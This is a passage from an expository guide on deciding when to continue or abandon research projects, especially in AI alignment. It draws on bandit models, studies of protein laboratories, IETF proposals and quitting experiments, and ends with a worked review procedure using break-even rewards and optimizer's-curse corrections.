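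Index rules become less reliable too. Caro and Gupta proposed calculating each project's Gittins index from its worst-case probabilities. This doesn't give the best plan for several projects if an imaginary opponent chooses new probabilities each month, because the opponent can consider the state of all the projects, which makes them no longer independent. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2019), in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty*, prove that choosing by such an index is still optimal for independent projects, but only under a weaker definition of "optimal".

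Caution can also change the order of projects. Suppose the researcher's belief is between 20% and 40% for the detector and between 55% and 65% for the proof. If she uses the midpoints, she should start with the detector, as before. If she uses the lower ends, she should start with the proof, because its index is 1.15 and the detector's is 1.0. Cohen and Treetanthiploet note that the ordinary Gittins index, by contrast, tends to favour uncertain options because they might turn out well. In their numerical example, the cautious version is optimistic in some situations and pessimistic in others.

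For alignment, the worst case also depends on whether the researcher is guarding against wasting her own time or against harm to the world. Suppose the chance that hidden objectives become a serious danger is between 10% and 50%, and that a working detector is worth 80 months if they do and nothing otherwise. If she is guarding against wasting her time, she should assume 10%. R is then 8, the threshold is 100%, and she shouldn't start. If she is guarding against the worst outcome for the world, and the danger would do far more harm than a detector could prevent, she should assume 50%. R is then 40, and she should work on the detector until her belief falls to 20%.

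## How laboratories and researchers decide in practice

Economists have studied how people make the decisions that these models are meant to guide, and whether following a model would have helped them. Their evidence comes from protein laboratories, an internet standards body, American banks and experiments with volunteers.

### Choosing among 300,000 proteins

The largest study covers the Protein Structure Initiative, a $1.3 billion programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that ran from 2000 to 2015. Its laboratories tried to determine the three-dimensional structures of proteins, which helps researchers design drugs. Each protein was a project, and each experimental trial on it either produced the structure or failed. Zhuo (2025), in *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, uses records of 961,260 trials on 335,553 proteins and focuses on the four largest laboratories,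 which ran 85% of the trials. About 98% of trials failed.

Every day, each laboratory could retry proteins that had already failed or try new ones, which makes this a very large bandit problem. To find out how much the laboratories gave up to learn about untried proteins, Zhuo first had to estimate what they believed at the time. The laboratories used machine learning to predict which trials would succeed, so Zhuo reconstructed those predictions for each day, using only the results available by then.

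Zhuo then compared ten rules that might explain which trials the laboratories chose. The best one gives each possible trial a score of

expected reward + √(a/n) − b × (time since the last trial on that protein),

where n is 1 for a protein's first trial, 2 for its second, and so on. The square root is a bonus for exploration. It is half as large for the fourth trial as for the first, because by then the laboratory has learned something about the protein. A large a means that a laboratory sacrificed a lot of expected reward to try new proteins, and a large b means that it tended to neglect old ones.

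Zhuo (2023) estimates a from a very large number of real choices like one from 30 May 2009. According to Zhuo's slides, *Exploit or Explore?*, one protein available to a laboratory that day had failed eight times but still had a predicted 6.9% chance of success on the next trial. Another was new and had a predicted chance of 0.12%. If the two structures were equally valuable and the time since the last trial didn't matter, a laboratory following the rule would choose the new protein only if the bonus for a first trial was worth more than about a tenth of a success.

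All four laboratories explored a good deal. When Zhuo fitted the rule to earlier years and tested it on later ones, it gave an average probability of 73% to 87% to the trials the laboratories ran and less than 1% to those they passed over. An approximate Gittins index explained their choices much less well. Nobody at the laboratories was calculating the rule. They described their approach as giving many proteins one trial each and then returning to those that seemed important or promising.

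*Exploit or Explore?* (Zhuo, 2022), an earlier version of the study, estimated that without exploration the laboratories would have produced 51% fewer structures and received 57% fewer citations. The 2023 slides put the loss from doing without machine learning at only 7% of structures. The 2025 version drops the 51% and 57% figures, and its simulation results are more mixed. The table shows how the total reward would have changed if each laboratory had replaced its own estimated rule with a simpler one.

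| Rule | California | Illinois | New Jersey | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the highest expected reward | +25% | −71% | −65% | below zero |
| Approximate Gittins index | +10% | −42% | −37% | −94% |
| Try each new protein once, then choose the highest expected reward | +28% | −43% | −46% | −37% |

Three laboratories would have done much worse without exploring, but the California laboratory would have done better. Zhuo can't fully explain the difference. The New York records are unreliable because over half of the successful trials have missing or misordered dates.

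The laboratories' problem violates the conditions of the Gittins index theorem, so the index's poor results don't contradict it. A result on one protein changes the estimates for similar ones, and a protein's chances can change while nobody works on it. The version in the table also uses a discount factor of 0.95. If that applies to each day, as the model's daily periods suggest, a reward loses about half its value in two weeks and the index gives little weight to exploration.

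Nobody knows how the trials that the laboratories passed over would have turned out, so the simulations use a second statistical model to predict their results. The estimated bonus may reflect duty as well as a wish to learn, since the NIH assigned many of the proteins and every protein got at least one trial. The laboratories also never formally abandoned a protein, so the study tests how they divided their effort rather than when they quit.

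In simulations, if the Illinois laboratory had known every protein's true chance of success, always choosing the highest expected reward would have earned it 91% more than its own rule. With fairly large errors in the predictions, the same policy would have earned 25% less, while a rule with an exploration bonus would still have earned 17% more. A researcher whose probabilities are mostly guesses therefore has a stronger reason to try several projects before settling on the one that looks best.

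### Good ideas among the abandoned ones

Studies of innovation usually start from patents or published papers, so they leave out the ideas that people gave up. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary organisation that develops internet standards, keeps a public record of both published and abandoned proposals. Using this record, Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2018), in *Learning When to Quit*, estimate that 60% of proposals are good enough to publish, but that only a third of these get through review. These estimates imply that about 20% of all proposals succeed and that half of the abandoned ones were publishable.

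Nobody can observe the quality of an abandoned idea, so this result depends on a model. Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino's 2017 draft of *Learning When to Quit* applies an early version of it to 16,268 proposals begun between 1996 and 2009. A proposal is either good or bad, and its authors don't know which. Only a good proposal can have a breakthrough, which may come at any revision. After that, its authors know it deserves publication and only have to finish it. As with the detector, they become less confident that the proposal is good with each revision that brings no breakthrough, and they give up when another revision would cost more than they expect to gain from it. The model measures a published proposal's value by the number of US patents that later cite it, and the cost of a revision varies at random.

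The random costs make it possible to estimate how many abandoned ideas were good. Suppose 100 teams have written three drafts without a breakthrough. Fifty become too busy to continue, and 30 of the other 50 eventually publish. If the busy teams' ideas were no worse than the rest, about 30 of their abandoned proposals were probably good too, and perhaps more, since some of the teams that continued may have dropped good ideas later. Fitting the model means finding the share of good ideas and the speed of learning that best match how many proposals end in publication or abandonment after each revision.

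If authors often stop because they privately suspect their idea is weak, the abandoned proposals are worse than the model assumes and the 60% is too high.

Even if the estimate is right, the authors may have been right to drop two thirds of the good ideas, since under the best rule for the detector the researcher still drops 58% of the feasible projects she starts. The value of the authors' other work also matters. When Ganglmair and colleagues simulated policies, a research subsidy increased output more than a publication prize did, but the prize did better once they counted what the authors' time was worth elsewhere. This is probably because a subsidy also pays for work on bad ideas.

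Authors learned faster if they were experienced or if their proposal attracted more attention from the community. According to the 2017 draft, faster learners give up bad ideas sooner, but they also give up some good ones that needed a little longer, because they treat each revision without a breakthrough as stronger evidence against the idea.

### Quitting early in experiments

Economists can calculate the best moment to quit in an experiment, unlike in a real project. Hudja and Woods (2024) tested the single-project model directly in *Exploration versus exploitation*. Their subjects chose repeatedly between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that was either worthless or good. A good risky option paid out at random moments. The subjects knew the starting probability that the risky option was good, so they should have stayed with it until their estimate of that probability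 fell to a threshold.

The participants responded in the right direction to changes in the starting probability, the safe payoff and the discount rate. But they responded too little to the first two, and they typically quit too early. A researcher who behaved like them would stay longer with a more promising project, but not as much longer as she should.

It isn't clear why subjects quit early. An earlier version of the experiment, in Hudja's *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, found support for risk aversion as a possible factor. The published paper finds that risk aversion doesn't explain the early quitting, and that the results are consistent with subjects having wrong beliefs about exploration.

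In *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* (2024), Hudja and Woods also report that people explore too little when they have one uncertain option but too much when they have several, choosing options with a lower expected immediate payoff more often than the best strategy would. The survey describes an early version of their study *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit* (2025). The largest group of subjects in that study learned from the rewards they received but favoured whichever option they had chosen last. Subjects also chose more randomly when the options looked about equally good.

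These two findings conflict less than they seem to, because in both, people tend to leave a project too soon. "Exploring" means something different in each. A researcher with one uncertain project explores by continuing it, so exploring too little means quitting too early. When she has several projects, she explores by trying another, so exploring too much means switching too readily.

The survey also reports that Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) tested the multi-player models and found strong evidence that subjects leave costly exploration to others when they can see the results, as the theory predicts.

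Outside the laboratory, people often describe the opposite problem, settling on one option too early. *An exploration of exploitation bias* blames this habit for the four years its writer spent on a single maths problem without getting close to a solution.

### Quitting late with something at stake

Real projects have owners, and ownership can delay the decision to stop. In *Equity Stakes and Exit*, Elfenbein, Knott and Croson (2017) report an experiment with a known best time to close a firm. They gave some participants an equity stake, meaning the firm's actual cash flows and the right to decide whether it continued. These owners stayed too optimistic and left late, while participants without a stake left at nearly the best time. The researchers suggest that organisations could reduce the delay by using automated decision rules or choosing managers who are less overconfident about what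 they know.

This is the clearest evidence on what makes people stay too long, because the two groups faced the same decision. But it comes from a laboratory experiment, in which no participant had spent years on the firm or told colleagues it would succeed.

Elfenbein and Knott studied the timing of US bank closures. An early abstract of the study, quoted in the blog post *More on ACAC* (2011), reports that a substantial share of banks closed later than a rational owner would have closed them, even after allowing for the value of waiting. Most of the delay looked like caution about closing a bank that could have recovered, and some looked like escalating commitment to a failing one. The published version adds that the banks' behaviour doesn't fit the theory that owners hold on because re-entering the market later would be expensive. The study's weakness is that the researchers have to model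 what a rational owner would have known and done. If they assume the owner had more information than was available, they will classify some reasonable closures as late.

Long, Javad Nasiry and Yaozhong Wu found that participants in an online game took longer to abandon a failing project when they reviewed it more often. Each participant managed a simulated project with several stages, and reviewed it either at regular intervals or only a limited number of times, at moments they chose.

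In Roberts and Weitzman's model of continual review, extra reviews can't do harm because a rational funder can ignore them, but people may react differently. Participants in the game were more likely to quit after they saw the project's value fall, and frequent reviews may split one large fall into several small ones that never seem serious enough to make them quit. Participants quit most often in the middle of the project. Long's article gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, so the result is little reason to avoid frequent reviews, though it is a reason not to rely on them alone.

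### Whether cancellations get too much praise

Praising people who quit makes sense if those with a stake in a project tend to stay too long. *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources), asks whether this praise has gone too far. Its example is the Center for Effective Aid Policy, whose closure announcement received a score of 538 from the forum's voters. The writer has no strong view on whether the center should have closed, but thinks it was building relationships and expertise in a field where results may take years, and counts AI safety among such fields.

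The updating rule supports part of this argument. A group that needs three years to gain any influence has learned little about its prospects from two years without results. But those years still use up money and staff time, and its supporters need some other sign that the work is going well.

A commenter called Joey, who has followed many of the charities founded through the incubator AIM, replied that founders still err on the side of continuing. Joey expects that six new charities would have more impact if the weakest two closed after two years and their staff and funding went to the best two. Closing a third of them would be about double AIM's current rate.

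Two years of results are a noisy guide to quality, but the proposal could work even with considerable noise. Suppose the charities' true quality follows a normal distribution. If the results showed it perfectly, the best two of six would on average be 1.9 standard deviations better than the weakest two. If the correlation between results and quality were only 0.5, the two that looked best would still on average be 0.95 standard deviations better than the two that looked weakest. The proposal would fail if early results were unrelated to later success, or if the best projects tended to start slowly, as the original writer fears.

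In a reply to Joey, the writer pointed out that founders and funders may have good reason to disagree. A funder can give the money to a better charity, but a founder who closes her own charity may take a job that someone equally good would otherwise have filled, so her outside option is worth less to the world. If a month of the detector researcher's other work added only half as much as she had assumed, because someone else would have done the rest, her limit would rise from 4.3 months to 10.8, the same as if the reward had doubled.

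Neither side has data on what the closed charities would have achieved. A popular announcement doesn't show that people close too many projects. The number of closures doesn't show it either, because even a researcher who follows the best rule for the detector gives up on seven out of eight projects.

Whether it is worse to stay too long or quit too early also depends on what the researcher would do instead. For the detector, staying much too long does more harm if she would return to ordinary work, but quitting much too early can do more harm if she would only search for another project of the same kind.

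### What carries over to alignment research

The percentages from these studies don't transfer to alignment. The four protein laboratories each ran 20 to 65 fairly standard trials a day, while an alignment researcher may finish a handful of projects in several years. The IETF has a procedure for deciding that a proposal is good enough to publish, but no similar procedure exists for the detector.

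The conditions under which people quit early or late are more likely to carry over to alignment research. A researcher whose reputation depends on an agenda she founded resembles the participants with equity, so she should suspect that she will stay too long. Someone testing another person's idea has less at stake and may be more like the participants who gave up too soon. If so, telling all alignment researchers to quit faster would help the founder but harm the tester.

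Zhuo's method would suit automated alignment research better than research done by people. The AI agents in Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment tried many ideas and received a numerical score for each attempt, much as the protein laboratories did. Someone with complete logs could estimate how much expected reward the agents give up to explore and whether they return to old ideas too often.

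Studying human researchers in the same way would require a record of the projects they dropped as well as those they finished. In the 2023 slides, Zhuo proposes keeping an open database of what researchers have tried, including their failures, and rewarding experience as well as success. At the IETF, an unpublished draft expires after six months unless its authors submit a new version, which records abandonment without anyone having to announce a failure. An alignment funder could do the same with project pages, and ask for the researcher's current belief about the project at each renewal.

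Researchers could use a small record to answer only simple questions. If other groups later succeeded with 10 out of 100 abandoned projects, the true share could be from about 5% to 18%. That would be enough to show that most projects were not dropped just before a success, but not to compare different kinds of project. A funder could learn more from the same number of projects by choosing at random which borderline ones get another three months. The extended projects would then be no better or worse on average than the others, which avoids the main weakness of the IETF estimates.

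## Carrying out a review with uncertain numbers

A researcher can review a project in an afternoon if she answers the questions in a fixed order and writes down her estimates before she calculates anything.

1. State what would count as success.
2. Name what she would do instead.
3. Estimate, as ranges, her initial belief, the average time to success, the reward and the time she would need to find another project.
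4. Update her belief for the months already worked.
5. Calculate the break-even value of the input she is least sure of.
6. Decide whether to continue, test, shelve or quit.
7. Write down the belief and the date at which she will stop.

The steps follow from the models, but nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

### Success and the alternative

Suppose a researcher has spent ten months on a theory project without success. She wants to use a neural network's internal structure to predict how often it will produce some rare and dangerous output.

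Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* gives a usable criterion for research of this kind. The research succeeds if it produces a method whose predictions about a network's outputs are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling. Somebody else could check a proof against that, whereas "understand rare behaviour better" is too loose. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a longer-term hope for such work, a pipeline that would estimate a model's probability of catastrophic failure and then train the model to reduce it. This hope belongs in the estimate of the reward, because it explains why a proof would be valuable. If she used it as the criterion, she could neither succeed nor fail for years.

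She also needs to name an alternative project. In the interview *How I select alignment research projects*, Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, says that projects often make some progress, but too slowly, and never produce a clear result. Continuing such a project is better than doing nothing, but she should compare it with the alternative. Perez finds it easier to leave a project when he has another in mind that excites him more. While crowd workers were slowly writing tests of models' behaviour for a side project, he spent a weekend getting a language model to write them. It produced hundreds, and he switched from his main project to the side project.

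Perez doesn't recommend that junior researchers run two projects at once, because keeping up with each one takes so much of their time. They can instead discuss other ideas with colleagues, write a two-page plan for one, and pause their current project for a week to test it.

A commenter objects that choosing projects that seem quick and that other people are already discussing leads to work somebody else would have done anyway. Perez replies that his approach suits people who think good agendas already exist but lack people to carry them out. Either way, the researcher should value an alternative less if somebody else would soon do the same work.

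### The theory project at month 10

The researcher started with a 25% belief that the project was feasible, and she thinks a feasible project of this kind takes 18 months on average. After ten months without success, her belief has fallen to about 16%. A month on her alternative is worth 1, so by the threshold rule she should continue only if her belief times the success rate times the reward is above 1.

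She is least sure of the reward, so she solves for it. If m is the average time to success, t the months already worked and p₀ the initial belief,

break-even reward = m × (1 + e^(t/m) × (1 − p₀)/p₀).

This gives 18 × (1 + 1.743 × 3), or about 112 months. She now only has to judge whether the proof is worth more than about nine years of her ordinary work, without estimating its exact value.

If the average time is 36 months, ten months without success are weaker evidence against the project, and her belief is 20%. But success would also take longer on average, so the break-even reward rises to 179 months. The table shows the same calculation for colleagues who started with other beliefs.

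| Initial belief | Belief now, if the average is 18 months | Break-even reward | Belief now, if the average is 36 months | Break-even reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 300 | 8% | 464 |
| 25% | 16% | 112 | 20% | 179 |
| 50% | 36% | 49 | 43% | 84 |

Many disagreements don't affect the decision. Suppose everyone accepts a reward of 150. A colleague who started at 10% would quit and one who started at 50% would continue, whether the average time is 18 months or 36. Only someone who started near 25% needs to settle which time is right. If the reward is 40, everyone should quit, and if it is 500, everyone should continue.

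She can solve for the other inputs in the same way. With the reward at 150 and only one other estimate changed at a time, she should continue if her initial belief was above 19%, if the average time is between 4 and 28 months, or if a month on the alternative is worth less than 1.34. An average below 4 months would be a reason to quit because a feasible project would almost certainly have succeeded by now.

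If she has no particular alternative and would look for another theory project of the same kind, the decision depends on the search time, and the reward cancels out, as it did in the earlier time limits. At month 10 she should stay if finding a new project would take more than about 2.5 months, or more than 1.1 months if the average time is 36 months.

### Where the inputs come from

Her group's past projects are the natural reference class, as long as she includes the ones it dropped. Suppose the group has finished two of eight theory projects, after 12 and 16 months, and dropped the other six after ten months each. If all six were infeasible, a quarter of the group's projects are feasible, and those take 14 months on average. If all six were feasible, the group spent 88 months on the eight projects and finished two, so the average is 44 months per finished project.

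The break-even reward at month 10 is 100 months on the first reading and 44 months on the other. A reviewer should vary the chance and the time together. Combining the lower chance of 25% with the longer time of 44 months, as a cautious reviewer might, gives a break-even reward of 210 months, but the record hardly supports that pair. If feasible projects took 44 months on average, the group would have been lucky to finish both of its feasible ones within 16 months. Two successes in eight projects are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%, so the record is too small to settle her colleagues' disagreement over 10% and 50%.

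Larger reference classes usually fit less well. AI Impacts, a research group, recorded how long conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia took to resolve, as Bergal describes in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. The times closely follow an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. The exponential shape somewhat supports the assumption of a constant success rate. But at that rate, mathematicians would resolve only 0.5% of open conjectures in any ten months, which would imply that hardly anyone should start a theory project. As Bergal points out, conjectures may be famous partly because they were unusually hard. The half-life also measures the efforts of all mathematicians over calendar time, not one person's months of work.

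These records stop in 2020, before AI systems began to solve open problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that many mathematicians now speak of a phase transition in AI models' mathematical ability. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers says that GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, at its first attempt, a problem he had worked on for a considerable time. A theorist stuck on a lemma should give it to the best model she can get before estimating how long the rest will take. If the model fails, she has learned little about whether the lemma is true.

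To check her estimate of how fast the work will go, she can compare her past estimates with how long those tasks took. If her tasks usually take one and a half times as long as she predicts, she should replace 18 months with 27, which raises the break-even reward to 144.

She can check her probabilities in the same way. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, asks staff who recommend a grant to make predictions with a percentage and a date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports on 743 predictions that staff had scored as true or false. At most levels of confidence, events happened about as often as staff expected. Slightly more than half of the predictions above 90% came true, but there were only eight of them. Staff gave the events they thought least likely an average chance of 6%, and 12% of those events happened. A researcher who raised her probability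 from 6% to 12% would halve her break-even reward from 300 months to 150.

The staff made most of their predictions in seconds or minutes and usually scored them themselves. The predictions were only a little more accurate than answering 50% every time. A researcher who copies the practice should spend longer on each forecast and let a colleague score it.

Several judges are better than one if they answer separately. Perez sends his two-page plan to people who know about AI safety or about the experiments, and says the most useful comment at that stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it were extremely successful. Judges who write in the same document will read each other's comments, so the researcher should collect their numbers first. Suppose three judges give initial beliefs of 10%, 25% and 50%. She should average the beliefs, which gives 28% and a break-even reward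 of 97 months. Averaging the three break-even rewards instead would give 154 months, because the pessimist's 300 would count for too much.

Even experts find it hard to judge a project before anyone has done it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either a human expert or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older AI model. Reviewers had rated the ideas beforehand, and different reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas' scores fell by between one and two points on every measure. The human ideas kept their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, but their overall score fell by 0.6 points.

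For most measures, ratings from before and after the projects were carried out were only weakly correlated. Part of the reason may be that ratings from four or five reviewers are noisy even when the project is finished. At month 10, judges at least have results to look at, so the researcher should show them her failed attempts as well as the plan.

### Why the best-looking project disappoints

A researcher probably chose her project because it looked better than the others, which is a reason to distrust her estimate of its reward. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it is on average worth less than they estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. The highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high, as is the best test score among many training runs.

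"The Optimizer's Curse" (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example in which three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate gets 0.85 less than they expected, on average.

The disappointment is smaller when one option really is much better than the rest. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best of three options 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. If they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The earlier figures for average disappointment were less than half as large in both cases.

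Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand. If errors and true values both follow normal distributions,

adjusted value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior average, where w = σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²).

Here σ_v is the standard deviation of the true values of comparable projects, and σ_e is that of the estimate's error.

Suppose comparable projects that succeeded were afterwards valued at 60 months on average, with a standard deviation of 40. The researcher thinks her proof would be worth 150 months, but she could easily be off by 60.

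| Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory project, one judge: 150 | 60 | 31% | 88 |
| Theory project, average of four independent judges: 150 | 30 | 64% | 118 |
| Another project, well understood: 110 | 20 | 80% | 100 |

Her own estimate of 150 is comfortably above the project's break-even reward of 112, but the adjusted estimate is well below it. If three more people independently came to the same average, the adjusted estimate would be just above 112.

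Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that someone can expect too much from a choice without having chosen badly. That is true when all the estimates are equally uncertain, because adjusting them then leaves their order unchanged. But in the table, where uncertainty differs, the adjustment puts the well-understood project ahead of the theory project with one judge. An inflated estimate can also change someone's decision about whether to quit, even if she has the order right, because she compares the reward with a fixed break-even value.

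Gelman also shows that the bias affects decision trees. If a researcher estimates the value of each later choice, assumes she will take the one that looks best, and averages the results, she will overestimate the value of the whole plan. The values given for staged plans in earlier sections depend on known probabilities and rewards, so real plans of this kind are probably worth somewhat less.

The main difficulty is choosing the prior. If comparable projects varied by 80 months instead of 40, her estimate of 150 would become 118 with the same number of judges. The formula also assumes a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, so it will shrink the estimate for a real breakthrough too much in a field where a few ideas account for most of the value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) discusses a version that depends less on a guessed prior because it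 shrinks estimates partly toward the average of the analyst's own estimates.

Companies that run many experiments can estimate the prior from data. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, adjust the estimated effects of experiments at Meta by an amount specific to each experiment, and report less bias than with existing methods. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the purpose, because estimating the winner's value accurately is a different problem from minimizing the loss from the choice. An alignment group with eight past projects can't make such refined corrections, but it can still ask what its last few successes turned out to be worth, and why the next one should be worth more.

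### Deciding, and writing down the next threshold

At an adjusted reward of 88, the theory project isn't worth continuing as it is, but a short test may be better than quitting. Suppose the researcher could spend two weeks trying to prove the simplest special case. She thinks she has a 90% chance of succeeding if the project is feasible and a 40% chance if it isn't. Success would raise her probability that the project is feasible from 16% to 30%, and failure would lower it to 3%.

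| Reward | Expected net gain from continuing without a test (months) | Expected net gain from testing first (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | none: she should quit | 0.4 |
| 118 | less than 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 150 | 1.0 | 5.6 |

Testing is the best option at all three rewards, so she doesn't have to decide which one is right. The test is worth running if the reward is more than about 80 months.

Before she starts, she should ask which results would change her mind. Dane Sherburn, who trained as an alignment researcher, asks this when choosing projects, according to *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects*. He also asks how easy a project would be to leave, which matters if she might shelve it until the work requires fewer resources.

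Perez considers it a red flag when a first experiment takes a month to set up, and looks for a simpler one that would give a similar signal. He admits that this helps less with conceptual work, where the researcher may be unsure which question to ask. If she is working on a proof and can't think of any special case to try, she may have that problem, and a week spent on the question could help her more than another month on the proof.

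Suppose the special case works. At a reward of 88, her new threshold is 18/88, or about 20%, and her belief will reach it after another nine months. She writes, "Stop at month 20 unless I have a proof that meets the criterion." She should keep to that date, since frequent reviews may make people slower to quit. She can also add a few dated predictions about intermediate results, such as a 60% chance of extending the proof to two-layer networks by March. If she gave complete success a 5% chance, she would learn almost nothing when it didn't happen.

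### Errors that spoil a review

The most damaging error is to lower the success rate at every review so that belief hardly falls. Suppose that at month 10 the researcher decides the problem is harder than she thought and needs another 18 months on average, so she raises the average time from 18 months to 28. At month 20 she raises it to 38. With the original average, her belief would fall to 10% by month 20 and 3.5% by month 40. If she keeps revising this way, it is 16% and 14% at those times and can never fall below 11%. At a reward of 150, her original threshold was 12%, which she would have reached at month 16 with the original average but now reaches only after more than twelve years.

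Her mistake is to use the slower rate for her belief and the old rate for her threshold. If the average is 28 months, the threshold at month 10 is 28/150, or 19%. Her belief is also 19%, so she should stop now. Applying the revision to both numbers makes her quit sooner.

She can reasonably become more pessimistic about speed, but ten months without success justify only a small change. If she had initially considered average completion times of 18 and 36 months equally likely, then, assuming the project is feasible, the chance of the longer one would have risen from 50% to 57%. The error is easy to spot in her records, because the expected completion date moves back by a month for every month she works.

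Other errors leave traces too.

| Error | How it shows | Effect at month 10 |
|---|---|---|
| She takes today's hunch as her initial belief and updates it again | She first wrote the belief down after the work began | Belief is 10% instead of 16%, and the break-even reward 182 instead of 112 |
| She counts calendar months, although half her time went elsewhere | Her log shows five months of work | Belief is 16% instead of 20%, and the break-even reward 112 instead of 89 |
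| She raises the reward to pass the break-even value | Each increase comes just after the calculation | A reward of 100 becomes 120, and she continues |
| She compares the project with doing nothing | Her reason is that it is "still making progress", and she names no alternative | Any chance of success seems enough |
| She changes what counts as success | The criterion differs from the one in the last review | Her belief now describes a different project |

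Most of these errors are visible only to someone who has the earlier figures. She should keep each review unaltered and start the next one by reading the previous one, preferably with a colleague who doesn't work on the project.
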